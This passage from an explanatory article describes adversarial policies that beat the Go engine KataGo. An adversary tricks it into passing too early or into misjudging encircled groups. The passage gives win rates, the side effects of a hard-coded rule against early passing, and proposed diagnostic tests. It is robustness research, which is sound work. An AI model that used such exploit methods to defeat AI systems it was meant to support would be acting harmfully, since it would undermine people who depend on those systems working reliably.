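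The misjudgement also occurs without the score term, since the other engines that Wu tested learned from wins and losses alone and still misjudge rings. KataGo's pursuit of points may still have contributed to the adversary's higher win rate against it. Researchers could check this by setting the score weight to zero and replaying the adversary's games against Latest.

### The passing attack and the rules

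The earlier adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which raises the question of goals in a different way. After 20.4 GPU-days of training, about 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train Latest, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest without search. In one published game, the adversary held a corner and had scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed, and the game ended.

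Human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead and awarded the game to KataGo. Under the computer rules, the stones counted because the algorithm could not prove KataGo's surrounding groups safe. The empty area around them bordered stones of both colours, so it counted for neither player.

Some readers suggested that KataGo had passed because its training or its settings made it play as people do. Wang and colleagues replied that they had turned off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. The network also receives the rules as input and had trained on variants of the rules they used. Wu estimated that those exact rules, apart from details that should not matter here, made up a few per cent of the training data, rising to perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

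A defender of KataGo could answer that the network was trained with the rules but on few positions in which this detail decided the game. The weakness would then matter little in practice, because a small search can try a pass by each player and score the board under the rules. In the researchers' later tests, even an adversary that modelled KataGo's search won only 8 per cent of games against Latest at 16 visits, down from 88 per cent at 8. The study's first version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, had reported a win rate above 50 per cent against KataGo with near-superhuman search, but the researchers later redid the tests with settings closer to those of ordinary matches.

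KataGo confidently forecast a large win when it was one move away from a heavy loss. If it had understood the scoring and passed out of a habit of human-style play, it would have forecast a loss. It therefore misjudged the result under the rules in force, even if it was right that the scattered stones could not survive good play. The ring attack involves no dispute about scoring, because the adversary actually captures the stones.

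Once Wang and colleagues added their hard-coded rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,600 evaluation games. But the rule caused a new kind of loss in some games with a seki, where neither player can safely move. In one position, Latest with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points. With the rule, the same network can't pass, so it plays into the seki, and its opponent captures the stones and wins by 25.5 points.

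This is a clear case of a loss without a misreading. The same network chooses correctly, but a rule overrides its choice. In the ring games, nothing comparable stops KataGo from playing the move it judges best.

### The early network that kept defending

The six-block network that resisted the adversary by defending too often shows the opposite mismatch, getting good results despite poor judgement. The adversary's win rate against it began to fall after about 220 million training steps, when the adversary was giving away most of the board to build one large target group. The adversary left many of its stones in atari around that group, and the network often captured them even when it could have gained more points elsewhere. Many of these captures happened to save the group.

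A stronger engine loses this accidental protection if it learns to stop making unnecessary defensive moves. That may partly explain why Latest was easier to trap than a network it could beat without difficulty.

The same caution applies to networks that now resist ring attacks. They may judge rings correctly, or they may have learned to capture the stones inside a ring whenever they can. Researchers could test this with pairs of positions in which the ring is in danger on one board and safe on the other, where the most valuable move is away from the ring. A network that judges the ring correctly should defend it only on the first board, while one that defends by habit would do so on both. Wu's hand-made sets of contrasting positions could supply such pairs if the developers kept some of them out of training.
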